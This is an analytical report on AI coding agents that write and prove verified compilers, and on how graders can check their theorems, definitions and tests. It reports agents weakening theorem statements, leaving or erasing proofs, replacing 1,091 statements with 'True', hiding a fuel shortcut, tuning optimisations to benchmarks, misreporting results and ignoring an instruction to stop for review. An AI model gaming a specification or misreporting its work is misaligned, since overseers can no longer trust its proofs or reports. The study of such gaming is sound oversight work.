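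Rinard reasons that code fitted to the benchmarks would need extensive changes before it worked on other programs. Most random inputs exposed a problem at first, but a modest number of repairs eliminated them all: five for the machine model and its printer, four for the source text, and fourteen for the optimisers and their checker. The compiler then handled new random inputs without further failures. Most of the repairs changed separate pieces of code, and an examination of each found nothing written only for the test cases. He concludes that Axon had isolated bugs and that neither the compiler nor the repairs showed evidence of reward hacking.

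The design supports that conclusion for the kinds of program that the generators produce. The repair agent had to validate most repairs on freshly generated inputs, so memorising the failing cases would not have been enough. But the new inputs usually came from the same generator, so a repair that worked only for that generator's output would have passed. A coding agent also wrote the test scripts and the prompts for the repair agents. The scripts found many faults, but any construct that they never generate remains untested.

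The hard-coded registers show how difficult the judgement can be. An agent that stopped as soon as the benchmarks ran would probably leave a printer that always writes w0, but this is also an ordinary programming mistake. The test shows that the fault was limited and easy to repair, but not why the agent made it.

Random programs also cannot reveal whether an agent has weakened a theorem, as Axon's sometimes did, because doing so leaves the compiled code unchanged. The study covers a single compiler for a small language, and Rinard cautions that its findings may not carry over to larger ones.

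### CompCert4Lean compared with CompCert

Unlike Axon's testers, Wang and colleagues had an original compiler to compare with CompCert4Lean. The port's theorem relates it only to its own Lean definitions, so they tested whether it behaves like CompCert 3.17. Their 22,062 test records included random programs, existing test suites, handwritten cases and replays of known CompCert bugs.

| Level | What they compared | Result |
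|---|---|---|
| Output | Exit status and printed output of the compiled programs | 37 discrepancies |
| Intermediate code | The complete program after each of nine stages | Identical for 18,807 programs with optimisation and 18,808 without |
| Definitions | 202 functions from the Lean specification and their CompCert counterparts | Identical on 37.4 million inputs |

Of the 37 discrepancies, 35 came from 20 programs that pass a structure to a function in a file compiled by GCC. CompCert and its port, CompCert4Lean, have their own convention for where to put the structure, so GCC's code read from the wrong place. When the same compiler compiled both sides of the call, all 20 programs gave the same results with CompCert, CompCert4Lean, GCC and Clang. The theorems for CompCert and CompCert4Lean don't cover calls to code from another compiler.

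The other two discrepancies involved undefined behaviour. In one, the program used a name reserved for the compiler. CompCert silently produced wrong output, but the port rejected the program.

Matching output is weak evidence of a faithful translation. If an optimisation is meant to remove repeated calculations and the port's version misses some of them, the compiled program is slower but prints the same results. The second level therefore compares the intermediate code, including every instruction and the exact bits of every floating-point constant. This comparison is more informative with optimisation switched on, because only three of the nine stages change the program when it is off.

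A comparison that never finds a difference might simply be unable to find one. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues deliberately altered passes of the port and ran the comparison on 180 programs:

| Pass | Alteration | Programs that revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Generation of intermediate code | Changed a rule for arranging branches | 55 |
| Inlining of functions | Misjudged which functions have only one call | 70 |
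| Renumbering of instructions | Used a different order | 179 |
| Constant propagation | Stopped simplifying conditions | 27 |
| Removal of repeated calculations | Forgot all loaded values after any store | 39 |
| Removal of dead code | Kept every unneeded store | 43 |
| Removal of unused definitions | Kept all of them | 72 |

The comparison detected every alteration and correctly identified the stage where it occurred. Every program revealed the renumbering change except one, which ran out of time. Each altered compiler still met the correctness theorem without changes to any proof, so the proof checker would have accepted all of them. The comparison can therefore catch translation errors that the proof does not rule out.

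The error in constant propagation was the hardest to catch, showing up in 27 of 180 programs, or 15 percent. At that rate, the same error in the real port would have shown up in about 2,800 of the 18,807 programs. Errors that show up this often are therefore very unlikely to remain in the passes that Wang and colleagues altered. They did not alter the pass that handles tail calls, where a function ends by calling another.

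The third level tests some of the definitions directly, which matters most for floating-point arithmetic, where no theorem connects the port's definitions to CompCert's. The inputs favoured difficult values such as signed zeros, "not a number" values and cases halfway between two roundings. This comparison also caught two deliberate errors, one on each side, added to check that it could detect a difference.

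### What a clean result leaves open

Even 18,807 identical results do not rule out rare faults. A random sample of that size would have about a 4 percent chance of missing a fault that affects one program in 6,000, and an 83 percent chance if the fault affects one in 100,000. These figures hold only if the test programs resemble the ones people will compile. CompCert's multiply-add bug appeared only when a program named that instruction explicitly, so testing any number of other programs would not have exposed it. The CompCert4Lean tests rarely use function pointers, functions with a variable number of arguments or certain kinds of multi-way branch.

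Two compilers can also agree because they share faulty code. CompCert4Lean reuses CompCert's front end and assembly printer, and both compilers use the same assembler. A bug like the one that gave an array three characters instead of four would affect both in the same way. Only a comparison with an independent compiler or a known answer could reveal it. In 362 of the test records, CompCert and the port agreed with each other but differed from GCC, Clang, CompCert's interpreter or the expected output. These cases are not evidence that the port mistranslates CompCert, but they are the first place to look for shared faults.

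Csmith's original tests had less of this problem because the compilers came from separate teams. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer to a Csmith program. They suggest this is because most compiler bugs are in passes that work on intermediate code, which differs greatly from one compiler to another. Coding agents may weaken that protection, because two compilers written by the same model might contain the same mistake about what C means.

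CompCert4Lean's tests also cover some passes less thoroughly than others. Wang and colleagues compared intermediate code only for the passes before register allocation, because the port has its own allocator, which legitimately chooses different registers. They tested the allocator and later passes only by comparing program output.

The largest gap is that the tests never run a whole program through the Lean semantics. They can therefore miss excess undefined behaviour in C, as an earlier section explained, or an assembly rule that sets the wrong flag after a comparison. If a flag rule were wrong, the compiled programs could still run correctly on a real processor, as Axon's benchmarks did, but the theorem would describe a machine that does not exist. The 202 functions cover much of the arithmetic that the semantics uses, but not the rules for what each instruction does with the results.

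Rinard's method could fill much of this gap. An agent would write an executable version of the Lean assembly semantics, prove that it matches the one in the theorem, and run random x86 instructions both in that version and on a processor. This would be harder than for Axon, because CompCert's model represents a pointer as a block of memory and a position within it, whereas a real pointer is a single number. The test would have to translate between the two, and an error in that translation could hide a fault or report one that does not exist. Instructions that work only on numbers avoid this problem, so it makes sense to test them first.

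## When the AI writes proofs for a compiler and semantics that already exist

Many of the faults that tests found in Axon were in definitions the agent had written. A grader has less to check when the languages were defined, and perhaps the theorem stated, before the agent started. CertiCoq is the clearest case, because people had written both the compiler and its semantics. The agents that optimised CompCert4Lean also started from a finished compiler with a fixed theorem, although other agents had translated its definitions from CompCert.

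### The pass and its template

The CertiCoq proof concerns a pass that puts programs into administrative normal form (ANF), in which every intermediate result has a name. CertiCoq can instead use continuation-passing style (CPS), in which each function takes an extra argument, a function that receives its result and carries on with the rest of the program. The two passes translate the expression f (g x) roughly as follows, where k stands for the rest of the program:

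    ANF:   let a = g x in
           let b = f a in
           return b

    CPS:   g x (fun a → f a k)

Human experts had spent several months proving the CPS pass correct. Paraskevopoulou, one of them, had also tried to prove the ANF pass by hand, but set the proof aside because it was too complex and took too long. In February 2026 she gave the ANF proof to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent first tried to complete an abandoned partial proof of about 1,200 lines and got stuck. She then had it start a new proof, using the finished CPS proof as a template.

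The published version of Paraskevopoulou's *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* reports about 6,000 lines for the AI's proof, compared with 4,200 for the human-written proof of the CPS pass, and a time of 94.5 hours. The preprint gave higher line counts for both proofs. In the preprint's breakdown, nearly all of the AI proof's extra length is in the main theorem, whose proof is about twice as long as the human-written one.

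### The theorem and its missing ingredient

The pass translates an expression e into a piece of code C with a gap at the end, and a variable r that holds e's result. For f (g x), C is the two *let* lines and r is b. In simplified notation, the main theorem is:

    if e yields v, and v′ is a target value that corresponds to v,
    then for every program rest:
        if rest, started with r = v′, can end with some result,
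        then C followed by rest can end with a corresponding result

The program *rest* must not use any of C's temporary names except r.

The theorem covers every possible *rest* for the same reason that the toy compiler's proof covers every starting stack. Suppose the pass translates the source program *let e₁ in e₂* into C₁ followed by C₂. The theorem for e₂ shows that C₂ followed by *rest* can stand in for *rest*. The theorem for e₁, with "C₂ followed by *rest*" as its *rest*, shows that C₁ can go in front of that code. Together, these two steps prove the theorem for the whole expression.

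The agent left *rest* out of its first version of the statement and added it only after Paraskevopoulou pointed out the omission. Without *rest*, the theorem for e₁ would have been useless when C₂ comes next, so the proof would have failed.

The main theorem is about a relation that allows any choice of unused names, whereas the pass takes names from a supply, so the agent also had to prove that the pass satisfies the relation. This was conceptually the simplest part of the work, but the agent struggled. It copied the whole CPS file and tried to fix the type errors one at a time. Paraskevopoulou finally corrected two proof commands by hand.

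The top-level result guarantees that every well-formed program has a translation. If the source program ends with a value, the translated program ends with a corresponding one.

### The counterexample for programs that run forever

The theorem covers only programs that terminate because the CPS proof's fuel inequality, described earlier, fails for the ANF pass. The agent's counterexample breaks down as follows:

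    source:       x₁ x₂                        3 steps: one application, two lookups
    translated:   let r = x₁ x₂ in return r    2 steps: one application, one lookup

These counts leave out the body of the function being applied. The source program runs out of time with two units of fuel. The inequality then requires the translated program to run out of time with two units or more, but two are enough for it to finish.

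This rules out the proof method but does not show that the pass is wrong. A program can run forever only by applying functions forever, and the translated program still takes at least one step for each application. Paraskevopoulou thought different step counts would probably make the proof work. CakeML avoids the problem by inserting instructions that only use up fuel. The agent identified the obstacle but could not overcome it. According to Paraskevopoulou's blog post *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), language models have since extended the proof to programs that run forever and to a richer source language, though "not without frustration". She found GPT-5.4 considerably better than Opus 4.6 at this task.

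### What the expert supplied

Paraskevopoulou sent 114 prompts over five days, during which the agent was active for about 63 hours. Many of the prompts were only instructions to continue or to prove a particular lemma next. A few supplied ideas that the proof needed. For example, if both parts of a pair are the variable x, the translated pair uses the same name twice, so a proof cannot assume that the names are all different. She told the agent to drop its own approach and try to prove that equal names always hold equal values, and asked it to tell her if the idea would not work.

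She caught faults that a successful build had hidden. "It compiled because you erased the proof," she wrote, and told the agent to restore it. The last two admitted steps in the main proof rested on a false assumption that certain variables could never coincide. The agent fixed this by adding a separate case for when they do.

Paraskevopoulou did not log her own hours, so there is no good estimate of how much human work the agent saved. The 94.5 hours also exclude inventing the proof technique, which was a large part of the earlier project. She thinks this kind of success requires a closely related finished proof and an expert who can see how it carries over, so a grader should not expect the same result from an agent that has neither.

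### Optimising CompCert with the theorem fixed

Wang and colleagues gave agents a more open-ended task. Each of three models had 24 active hours to make compiled programs run faster, once starting from CompCert4Lean and once from the original CompCert in Rocq. The models could change the compiler freely, as long as it stayed correct and compilation did not become too slow. The selected compilers from GPT-6-astra, the strongest of the three, keep the end-to-end theorem and its assumptions. Only C and assembly appear in the theorem's statement, so an agent can add passes between them without changing it.

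The table compares each selected compiler with the original CompCert 3.17. The SPEC inputs come from six larger programs, including the database SQLite, in an industry benchmark suite.

| Model | Version | Run time, 29 small programs | Run time, 10 SPEC inputs | Compilation time | New proved passes | Lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | Rocq | 2.3% lower | 2.2% lower | 1.05 times | 0 | 252 |
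| | Lean | 11.7% lower | 6.9% lower | 2.05 times | 3 | 2,833 |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | Rocq | 0.8% lower | 2.3% lower | 1.06 times | 0 | 128 |
| | Lean | 5.0% lower | 8.9% lower | 1.87 times | 0 | 136 |
| Kimi K3.1 | Rocq | 0.6% lower | 1.9% lower | 1.05 times | 0 | 27 |
| | Lean | 2.3% lower | 1.5% lower | 2.00 times | 0 | 23 |

GCC's code for the 29 small programs took about 20 percent less time than CompCert's, so even the best result leaves a considerable gap.

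Most of the changes adjusted existing rules of thumb, such as when to inline a function (replace a call with the function's body). CompCert's inlining proof holds whichever calls the compiler inlines, so an agent can change that choice without a new proof. Only GPT-6-astra added new passes, and it did so without human help after the initial instructions.

### Three new passes and two proofs

Two of the new passes, path splitting and loop unrolling, work by copying code. Path splitting applies to code like this:

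    before                                   after
    if c then x := 1 else x := 2             if c then (x := 1; y := x * 10)
    y := x * 10                                   else (x := 2; y := x * 10)

Before the change, the compiler cannot determine the value of x in the last line. Afterwards, it can replace one copy with y := 10 and the other with y := 20. Loop unrolling copies the body of a loop so that the compiler can optimise several iterations together.

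One simulation proof covers both passes. Its relation holds when the target program is at some copy of the source program's current instruction, with the same registers and memory, and the return addresses of any unfinished function calls also match. Every copy does the same thing as the original instruction and then moves to some copy of the next one, so the relation holds again after each step. The proof never uses the rule for choosing which copy comes next, so the agent could write two different rules and reuse the proof.

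The third pass swaps neighbouring instructions that do not affect each other, so that the program needs fewer registers at once:

    before                 after
    1:  a := x + 1         1:  b := y + 2
    2:  b := y + 2         2:  a := x + 1

After one step, the source program has computed a and the target program has computed b, so the usual relation between them fails. The agent added a case to the relation for this intermediate state. After the second step, the two programs agree again, because neither instruction reads the other's result and they write to different registers.

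Another part of the program might jump straight to line 2 to compute only b, so the pass puts the swapped pair in a new block of code and leaves the original line 2 in place for such jumps.

Some of the new passes reduced run time more than others. When the agent introduced loops with four copies of the body, run time over all 39 workloads fell from 0.971 to 0.935 of the original. Path splitting reduced it only from 0.922 to 0.921, and instruction scheduling from 0.902 to 0.897.

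### One run per setting

Wang and colleagues ran each model only once in each environment, so chance may explain part of the difference between Lean and Rocq. The starting points also differed. When the campaign began, programs compiled with the Lean version already took 1.8 percent less time to run than those compiled with CompCert, by the measurements used for GPT-6-astra. Relative to the start of each campaign, GPT-6-astra reduced run time over all 39 workloads by about 9 percent in Lean and 2.3 percent in Rocq.

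The same Lean starting compiler scored 0.982, 0.968 and 1.004 in the three sets of measurements, so a difference of two or three percent between campaigns is weak evidence. GPT-6-astra's lead in Lean is too large to dismiss as measurement error. Some of the small programs also ran on different inputs in the Lean and Rocq campaigns of GPT-6-astra and DeepSeek.

One possible explanation is that work went faster in Lean. GPT-6-astra completed full builds of the compiler and its proofs for 106 variants in Lean and 40 in Rocq, using a similar number of tokens for each language. Wang and colleagues caution that they cannot separate the effect of the model's skill in each language from the effects of the libraries, code layout or the agent's choices.

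### What a fixed theorem leaves unprotected

The two projects leave a reader with different things to check:

| | CertiCoq pass | CompCert4Lean campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Source and target semantics | Already existed | Already existed |
| Theorem | Agent drafted it, expert corrected it | Already existed |
| Compiler code | Already existed | Agent changed it |
| Proof | Agent wrote it | Agent extended it |
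| Main risk | A weak statement | A poor compiler |

The CertiCoq agent could edit any file in the project, and it weakened a statement. The older definitions had some protection because CertiCoq's proofs for other passes use the same target semantics. If the agent had changed the semantics to suit its own proof, a full rebuild would probably have broken one of those other proofs. The new theorem statements had no such protection until a later proof relied on them. A reader therefore has to check those statements and any definitions the agent added to express them, such as the relation between source and target values.

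Solidus falls between these cases. Paradigm used a "slightly modified fork" of semantics that the software company Nethermind had already written for both languages. A grader who trusts the originals can concentrate on the modifications.

With CompCert4Lean, a reader does not need to read the proofs of the new passes after confirming that the theorem and everything it depends on are unchanged. The final version still needs a complete build. DeepSeek built 48 variants in Lean within its 24 hours, but only two have a recorded full build that includes the proofs. Any edits to the assembly printer or other unproved code also need separate review.

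As with Axon, the theorem does not cover the speed of compiled code. Compilation itself can also become slower. GPT-6-astra's Lean compiler took 1.73 times as long as CompCert at the start of the campaign and 2.05 times as long at the end, so most of the extra time was there before the agent began. Its Rocq compiler took only 5 percent longer than CompCert on average, but 55 percent longer on SQLite.

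The compiler may also start to reject programs. One of DeepSeek's Lean versions changed the order in which the compiler lays out blocks of code, and could no longer compile SQLite because a validator rejected the layout. The correctness theorem allows this, since it applies only when compilation succeeds. DeepSeek's next version fixed the problem, which a test set without SQLite might not have revealed.

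An agent can also tailor its optimisations to the benchmarks used to evaluate it. Wang and colleagues inspected the compilers from GPT-6-astra and DeepSeek and found no code that recognised a benchmark by its name, source file or input. The optimisations depend on general properties such as the size of a function or the shape of a loop, but some are very narrow. GPT-6-astra added a rule that unrolls loops containing divisions only if they meet several limits on size and structure. DeepSeek chose its inlining thresholds based on benchmark performance.

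These rules are legitimate and may help other programs, but the agents tuned them on the same workloads that produced the final scores. Wang and colleagues do not claim that the improvements carry over to new programs. To find out, a grader would have to keep a set of programs hidden from the agent and measure how many still compile, how long compilation takes and how fast the compiled programs run.

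The grader should also make those measurements independently. DeepSeek's own summary for Lean left out one of the 29 small programs, and its summaries for Lean and Rocq used different methods. In both runs it found records of earlier optimisation work and continued, although its instructions were to stop for review. Wang and colleagues remeasured all its retained versions but could not establish that its search was independent of the earlier work.

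## When the AI also writes the definitions and the theorem

Axon's agent wrote the source language, the machine model and the theorems as well as the compiler, so nobody had an earlier version to compare them with. CompCert4Lean's agents also wrote thousands of definitions and statements, but they translated them from Rocq, so a reviewer could compare each one with its original. Solidus started from existing semantics, and its developers kept editing the specification while agents worked on the proof.

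### Axon in 34 days

Rinard supervised one coding agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which built Axon from nothing in 34 days. The definitions on which the theorems depend came early and quickly:

| Day | What the agent produced |
|---|---|
| 0 | The intermediate language and its semantics, for integers only, from one prompt |
| 1 | The first certificates and certificate checker |
| 4 | The source language and its semantics, from one prompt |
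| 6 | A proof that the checker is sound |
| 7 | The parser, the machine model and the code generator |
| 15 | Full support for arrays |
| 18 | Floating-point numbers |
| 20 | The first version that ran all the benchmarks correctly |
| 33 | The last changes connecting the proofs to the compiler driver |

The source semantics defines what correct compilation means, but the agent wrote it four days after the target language and revised it whenever the language grew. So the compiler was never held to a specification fixed at the start.

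The agent spent nearly all of its time searching for proofs and a negligible amount on everything else, including writing semantics and machine models. So it added new features well before it proved them correct, and Axon was unverified for most of the project. By the time the agent reached a difficult proof, the code, the definitions and the theorem statement were already written, and it could edit any of them.

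Sometimes the agent got stuck on a theorem that was false or very hard. Rinard often helped it make progress by widening the task. In one case, the agent added explicit type information for the temporary variables that the compiler creates, which made the theorem easy to prove. In other cases, he asked the agent why it was having trouble, looked for holes in the explanation, and asked whether another strategy might work.

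The agent also tried to prove less than the goal required by weakening conclusions, adding assumptions, or leaving part of a proof as *sorry* and arguing that this was acceptable. Rinard reports that essentially all of these attempts came during difficult proofs. He connects them with the agent's general bias towards small changes. It tended to keep the existing structure, even though it handled large rewrites well when pushed. He thinks clearer prompts might have kept it working towards the full goal. In later projects he agreed on a goal and a written plan with the agent before it started, and the work tended to go more smoothly.

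A supervisor can catch some of these compromises more easily than others. A search for *sorry* finds an omitted proof. But the supervisor can notice a weaker conclusion only if they remember the stronger one, which is difficult when the agent wrote both and the intended theorem exists only as a sentence in a prompt.

### What Rinard read and what he left unread

Rinard states that the correctness proofs removed any need to audit or even examine the verified code, and that he did not examine it. He did scan four unverified parts: the source semantics (about 200 lines), the machine model (500), the parser (650) and the assembly printer (580). Together they make up about 5 percent of Axon's Lean code. He judged them "broadly plausibly correct" and did not attempt a rigorous audit.

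For the code generator, his claim holds up well. The proofs exposed three bugs there and in register allocation that tests could easily have missed:

- The compiler generated no code for copying a floating-point variable from the stack to a register.
- The code that collects variables needing a location skipped those in boolean expressions.
- Two registers with different names in the intermediate language could be the same machine register, so writing to one changed the other.

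In each case a proof failed until the agent fixed the problem, and nobody had to read the code generator.

The claim is harder to apply to definitions used in both the compiler and the theorem, such as the check for well-formed programs and the memory layout described earlier. Lean introduces these definitions with the same keyword, *def*, as any other function. Someone who skips all the verified code will therefore miss definitions that determine part of the theorem's meaning. Rinard explains both definitions in his paper's prose, but his list of what he scanned includes neither them nor the theorem statements.

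Scanning also missed several faults. Rinard later ran random tests, which led to seven repairs in the parts he had scanned, five in the machine model and assembly printer and two in the parser. One of the faults reversed the order of negative floating-point numbers. A reader who finds 500 lines of instruction definitions plausible has therefore learned little about whether each one matches the processor.

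In *Paper*, a notice on the newsgroup comp.compilers, Levine (2026) called the claim that AI-written proofs make testing unnecessary "a wee bit aggressive". Rinard's position is more limited. He used tests throughout the project and recommends them for unverified code and to catch wrong assumptions about the machine. But the abstract Levine was introducing describes "fully machine checked proofs that guarantee the correctness of the generated code", which a reader could easily take to cover the definitions too.

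### The first audit of CompCert4Lean

For CompCert4Lean, Wang and colleagues divided CompCert into 166 units. Agents translated the definitions and theorem statements of many units in parallel and could leave most proofs for later. Other agents compared the translations with the Rocq source before the main proof work began, because a mistake in a shared definition could spoil any work that depended on it.

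The first audit found two large problems. In 1,091 places, the translation had *True* where a proposition should have been. In simplified form, a worker had turned

    theorem pass_correct : (a long statement about one compiler pass)

into

    theorem pass_correct : True

The second problem was in the build. Lean compiles a project from a root file that imports the other modules, but CompCert4Lean's root file imported none of the translated ones. The build of the "whole project" had therefore compiled only the root file, and its success was no evidence that the translated modules compiled.

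Most of the statements replaced with *True* would probably have been caught eventually even without early review. A later proof that relies on such a lemma fails, because *True* gives it nothing to use, and somebody has to restore the lemma. In these cases, early review mainly saved the agents from doing a great deal of proof work that depended on erased lemmas. It mattered more for the few statements that no other proof uses, including the main theorem, because no later failure would have exposed the erasure.

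The audit also found hidden default settings, rules with missing conditions, and modules that relied on the wrong version of a shared definition. Reviewers classified findings by severity, and at the peak 104 units had at least one critical finding. This count includes units that lacked evidence of a correct translation, so it overstates the number with actual errors.

The expert who directed the work also made a mistake while planning the repair. He tentatively suggested replacing each *True* with *sorry*. This would have put *sorry* in place of the statement instead of its proof, so the project would have contained theorems about unspecified propositions. The agent corrected him, saying that workers should restore the exact statements and leave only the proofs unfinished.

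### Eleven rounds of review

Wang and colleagues ran eleven broad rounds of definition review, each followed by repairs. In the last round, one unit still had a critical finding, and a targeted recheck of two repaired units resolved the remaining issues. Review and repair used about 59 percent of the recorded tokens, more than twice the share used by the automated proof work that followed. They note that fewer rounds might have been enough, though this was clear only in hindsight, because the last problem whose repair affected much of the project was found in the third round.

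A further series of reviews checked the list of theorems still to prove. One of its findings shows how fine the comparison became. CompCert uses a relation meaning "this list contains an element equivalent to x". The Rocq source defines it by two rules:

- x is in the list if it is equivalent to the first element;
- x is in the list if it is in the rest of the list.

A separate lemma proves that this definition is the same as "there is a y in the list that is equivalent to x". The Lean translation had used this second description as the definition, which made the lemma trivial. The two versions are logically equivalent, so no theorem's meaning had changed. But proofs elsewhere in CompCert use case analysis on the two rules, which the translated definition no longer had, so the agents restored the original form.

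In the final round of reviews, 25 of the 166 units had no accepted result. After a limited repair and a targeted recheck, the expert decided to stop and waived two planned checks: a complete review cycle and an external review of the whole project. Wang and colleagues do not count these checks as passed, and they describe the decision as an engineering judgement with residual risks.

How much this matters depends on what the 25 units contain. The later proof and the comparison with CompCert's intermediate code give good evidence that an optimisation works, but they would not reveal a slightly too permissive rule in the C or assembly semantics. A grader could identify which of the 25 units contain definitions that the main theorem depends on, and have someone finish reviewing those.

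AI also did almost all of the review. Wang and colleagues classified the 1,071 substantive messages the expert sent during the migration. Of these, 951 dealt with workflow, such as assigning tasks and scheduling reviews, and 117 reviewed or discussed technical matters. Only three proposed a technical solution, and one of those was the suggestion about *sorry*. These counts do not measure how much the expert read, but he raised none of the audit's issues himself.

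*QED* (2026), which describes a multi-agent system for open mathematical problems, reports that a single agent asked to check the problem statement, the citations, the logic and every step tended to spread its attention thinly and miss critical errors. This is a reason to divide such review into narrow tasks.

### Two faults that the reviews missed

Two mistakes got through all the reviews and surfaced only when agents could not finish proofs. An earlier section mentioned both.

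One was a theorem about floating-point formats. A format has a precision *prec* and a maximum exponent *emax*, and a number consists of a mantissa m and an exponent e, with value m × 2^e. The theorem concerns numbers in the format's standard form and states that any such number below 2^emax passes a test for fitting the format. The Rocq version assumes that 0 < prec and prec < emax. The Lean version had lost both assumptions, and the agents found this counterexample:

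    prec = 2,  emax = 1
    m = 1,  e = 0                    the number is 1

    is it below 2^emax?              1 < 2,  yes
    does it pass the test?           needs e ≤ emax − prec,  0 ≤ −1,  no

The original theorem excludes this format because 2 < 1 is false. Lean checked the counterexample, so the agents had proof that the translated statement was wrong. The project's rules allowed them to reopen the statement with that proof, but would not have allowed it after only a failed search for a proof.

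The other mistake was in the functions that convert between single and double precision. Each format stores the number 1 with its own standard mantissa:

    single precision:    1 = 2^23 × 2^−23
    double precision:    1 = 2^52 × 2^−52

To widen a single-precision number to a double, the port passed its mantissa and exponent directly to the function that packs a double. That function requires a mantissa already adjusted to the double format. Given 2^23 instead of 2^52, it produced the bit pattern 8,388,608 (2^23), which represents 2^−1051 as a double and becomes 0 when converted to an integer. Narrowing also failed. The integer 1 became 0 when it was converted to double and then narrowed to single.

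The repair adjusts the mantissa before packing and rounds it when the new format is narrower. Widening the number 1 would have exposed the fault, so agents could have found it long before the proof stage by running the definitions on simple values.

Both of these mistakes blocked a proof. They give no estimate of how many mistakes remain that would not block one, such as an unnecessary assumption or a semantic rule that is slightly too permissive.

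### A specification that changed during the proof

Solidus took more than 1,700 hours of agent time, about ten weeks, and cost roughly $150,000 at list prices. According to Paradigm, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did most of the work through the coding agent Codex. Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, handled some of the hardest proofs, and Claude Fable 5 took part in the final steps.

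Paradigm describes the project as far from fully automated, although no human read or wrote its code. One reason was that the specification had to change along the way, because it was not clear until the agents were deep into the proof what they could prove about the compiler. People decided which edits were acceptable and which would violate the spirit of the compiler. Paradigm warns that leaving such decisions to agents tends to lead to drift or reward hacking.

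One change concerned calls to other contracts. Agents spent days trying to prove that source and compiled programs behave alike in every state of a particular model of the outside world. Paradigm's staff then suggested a different theorem:

    for every deterministic outside world,
    if the same call gets the same answer in both programs,
    then the two programs produce the same output

This theorem is stronger because the particular model is just one of the outside worlds it covers. It is also easier to prove because the proof no longer has to deal with that model's details. Similarly, the toy compiler's proof became possible once it covered every starting stack.

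That edit improved the specification, but others could have weakened it, and an outsider cannot tell from the finished theorem which edits people accepted or rejected. Since nobody read the Lean code, the people who made these decisions must have relied on descriptions of the edits, probably written by the agents. An agent that misunderstood an edit would also describe it wrongly. A record of every change to the statement, with the old and new versions side by side, would let a grader repeat the decisions without relying on the descriptions.

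The final theorem leaves two gaps that Paradigm acknowledges. It guarantees that compiled programs are correct but not that the compiler accepts every valid program, which Paradigm checks only with tests. It also covers compilation only from the intermediate language Yul. Paradigm plans to compile from Solidity, the language of most Ethereum contracts, which had no formal semantics. Paradigm therefore had one written, expects it to contain many mistakes, and has invited the public to find them. The only reference for checking the semantics is the existing compiler, solc, so a semantics corrected until it always agrees with solc will also reproduce solc's bugs.

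### An early snapshot of VerifiedJS

The research organisation Basis tried a similar project with a compiler from JavaScript to WebAssembly, a low-level format that browsers can run. The public dashboard of VerifiedJS (2026) shows the project on 19 March 2026, at the start of a run with four agents named *jsspec*, *wasmspec*, *proof* and *supervisor*. The names suggest that the work was deliberately divided. When a different agent writes the specification, the proving agent has less opportunity to adjust it to suit its proof.

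At that point the compiler could translate simple arithmetic programs and run them. WebAssembly software rejected programs with function calls because some supporting functions did not exist yet, and a constant such as 1.5 could turn into 0. The correctness proofs for the main translation passes were still to be done. The only proof marked complete was for the optimiser, which returned its input unchanged.

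The dashboard's headline figure was 12 uses of *sorry*. This count is easy to track, but it would have been a poor guide to CompCert4Lean because it would not have included 1,091 erased statements. The count also falls if an agent deletes a difficult theorem.

A more promising feature was a file in which agents were to record goals they could not prove, what they had tried, and whether the problem needed to go to a supervisor. An agent with no acceptable way to report failure has more reason to change the theorem. The file was still empty in the snapshot, which is too early to show whether it helped.

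### Mistakes and gaming

Researchers use different names for similar behavior. Rinard describes Axon's agent as bailing out of difficult proofs. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for weakening a statement, leaving a *sorry* or introducing an axiom. *QED* uses the same term when a model changes a quantifier, restricts the domain or proves only a special case, and then presents the result as the original theorem.

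A specification is mistaken if the agent misunderstood what it was supposed to define. It is gamed if the agent changed it because the change would get the proof accepted. Gaming in this sense requires no wish to deceive. The resulting Lean text can be identical in both cases, so a grader has to look for the cause elsewhere. Two useful clues are whether the fault made the proof easier and whether the agent reported it:

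| Fault | Effect on the proof | Did the agent report it? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axon: part of a proof left out | Easier | Yes, with a justification | An open compromise |
| Axon: weaker conclusion or extra assumption | Easier | Not stated | Avoiding a hard proof |
| CertiCoq: fuel set to zero | Easier | No | Avoiding a hard proof |
| CompCert4Lean: statements replaced by *True* | Trivial | Not stated | Unclear |
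| CompCert4Lean: lost format assumptions | Impossible | Yes, with a counterexample | Mistake |
| CompCert4Lean: faulty conversion | Impossible | Yes, with a counterexample | Mistake |
| Axon: reversed floating-point order | Little or none | No | Probably a mistake |

The two faults that made proofs impossible are the clearest cases, because an agent trying to get its work accepted would gain nothing from stating a false theorem. CompCert4Lean's agents also responded well when they found the faults. They proved that the statements were false and waited for permission to change them.

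The fuel example is the strongest evidence of something worse than a mistake, because the agent knew about the difficulty and did not mention it. But the report does not show whether the agent thought the weaker lemma was good enough or was only trying to satisfy the proof checker.

The 1,091 erased statements are harder to interpret. These workers were allowed to leave most proofs unfinished, so they had little to gain by choosing *True* because it is the easiest statement to prove, even though the erasures look like gaming. They did avoid the work of translating the statements. Some workers may have meant *True* as a placeholder, perhaps because a definition they needed did not exist yet. Wang and colleagues describe the erasures as errors and do not give a cause.

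Honest mistakes can be as persistent as gaming. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes a 2025 project in which Claude Code translated a paper on concurrent programs into Lean under an expert's supervision. In rare cases, the agent misunderstood a concept without causing a build error, wrote the misunderstanding into comments, and relied on them in later sessions. The expert found these mistakes hard to undo and thought they probably made the project slower than working by hand. More than 60 percent of the Lean code was definitions, so a person still had to judge most of the code after Lean accepted the theorems.

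The same problem could arise with Axon's working method. In his later comparison of optimisations, Rinard typed 188 prompts with a median length of 42 characters. The agent wrote another 40 prompts, mostly to pass work from one session to the next, and these averaged 288 lines. Those prompts could also pass on a wrong idea about what a theorem should cover, and a short prompt from Rinard would be unlikely to correct it, though he does not report a case of this.

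None of these projects can show how often agents game a specification. Each is a single development, and its report describes only the faults that somebody noticed. An experiment could better separate gaming from ordinary misunderstanding. Researchers would give many copies of an agent the same specification to write, tell some of them they will also have to prove a compiler correct against it, and vary how hard that proof is. If the specifications became weaker as the proof became harder, misunderstanding could not explain the difference.

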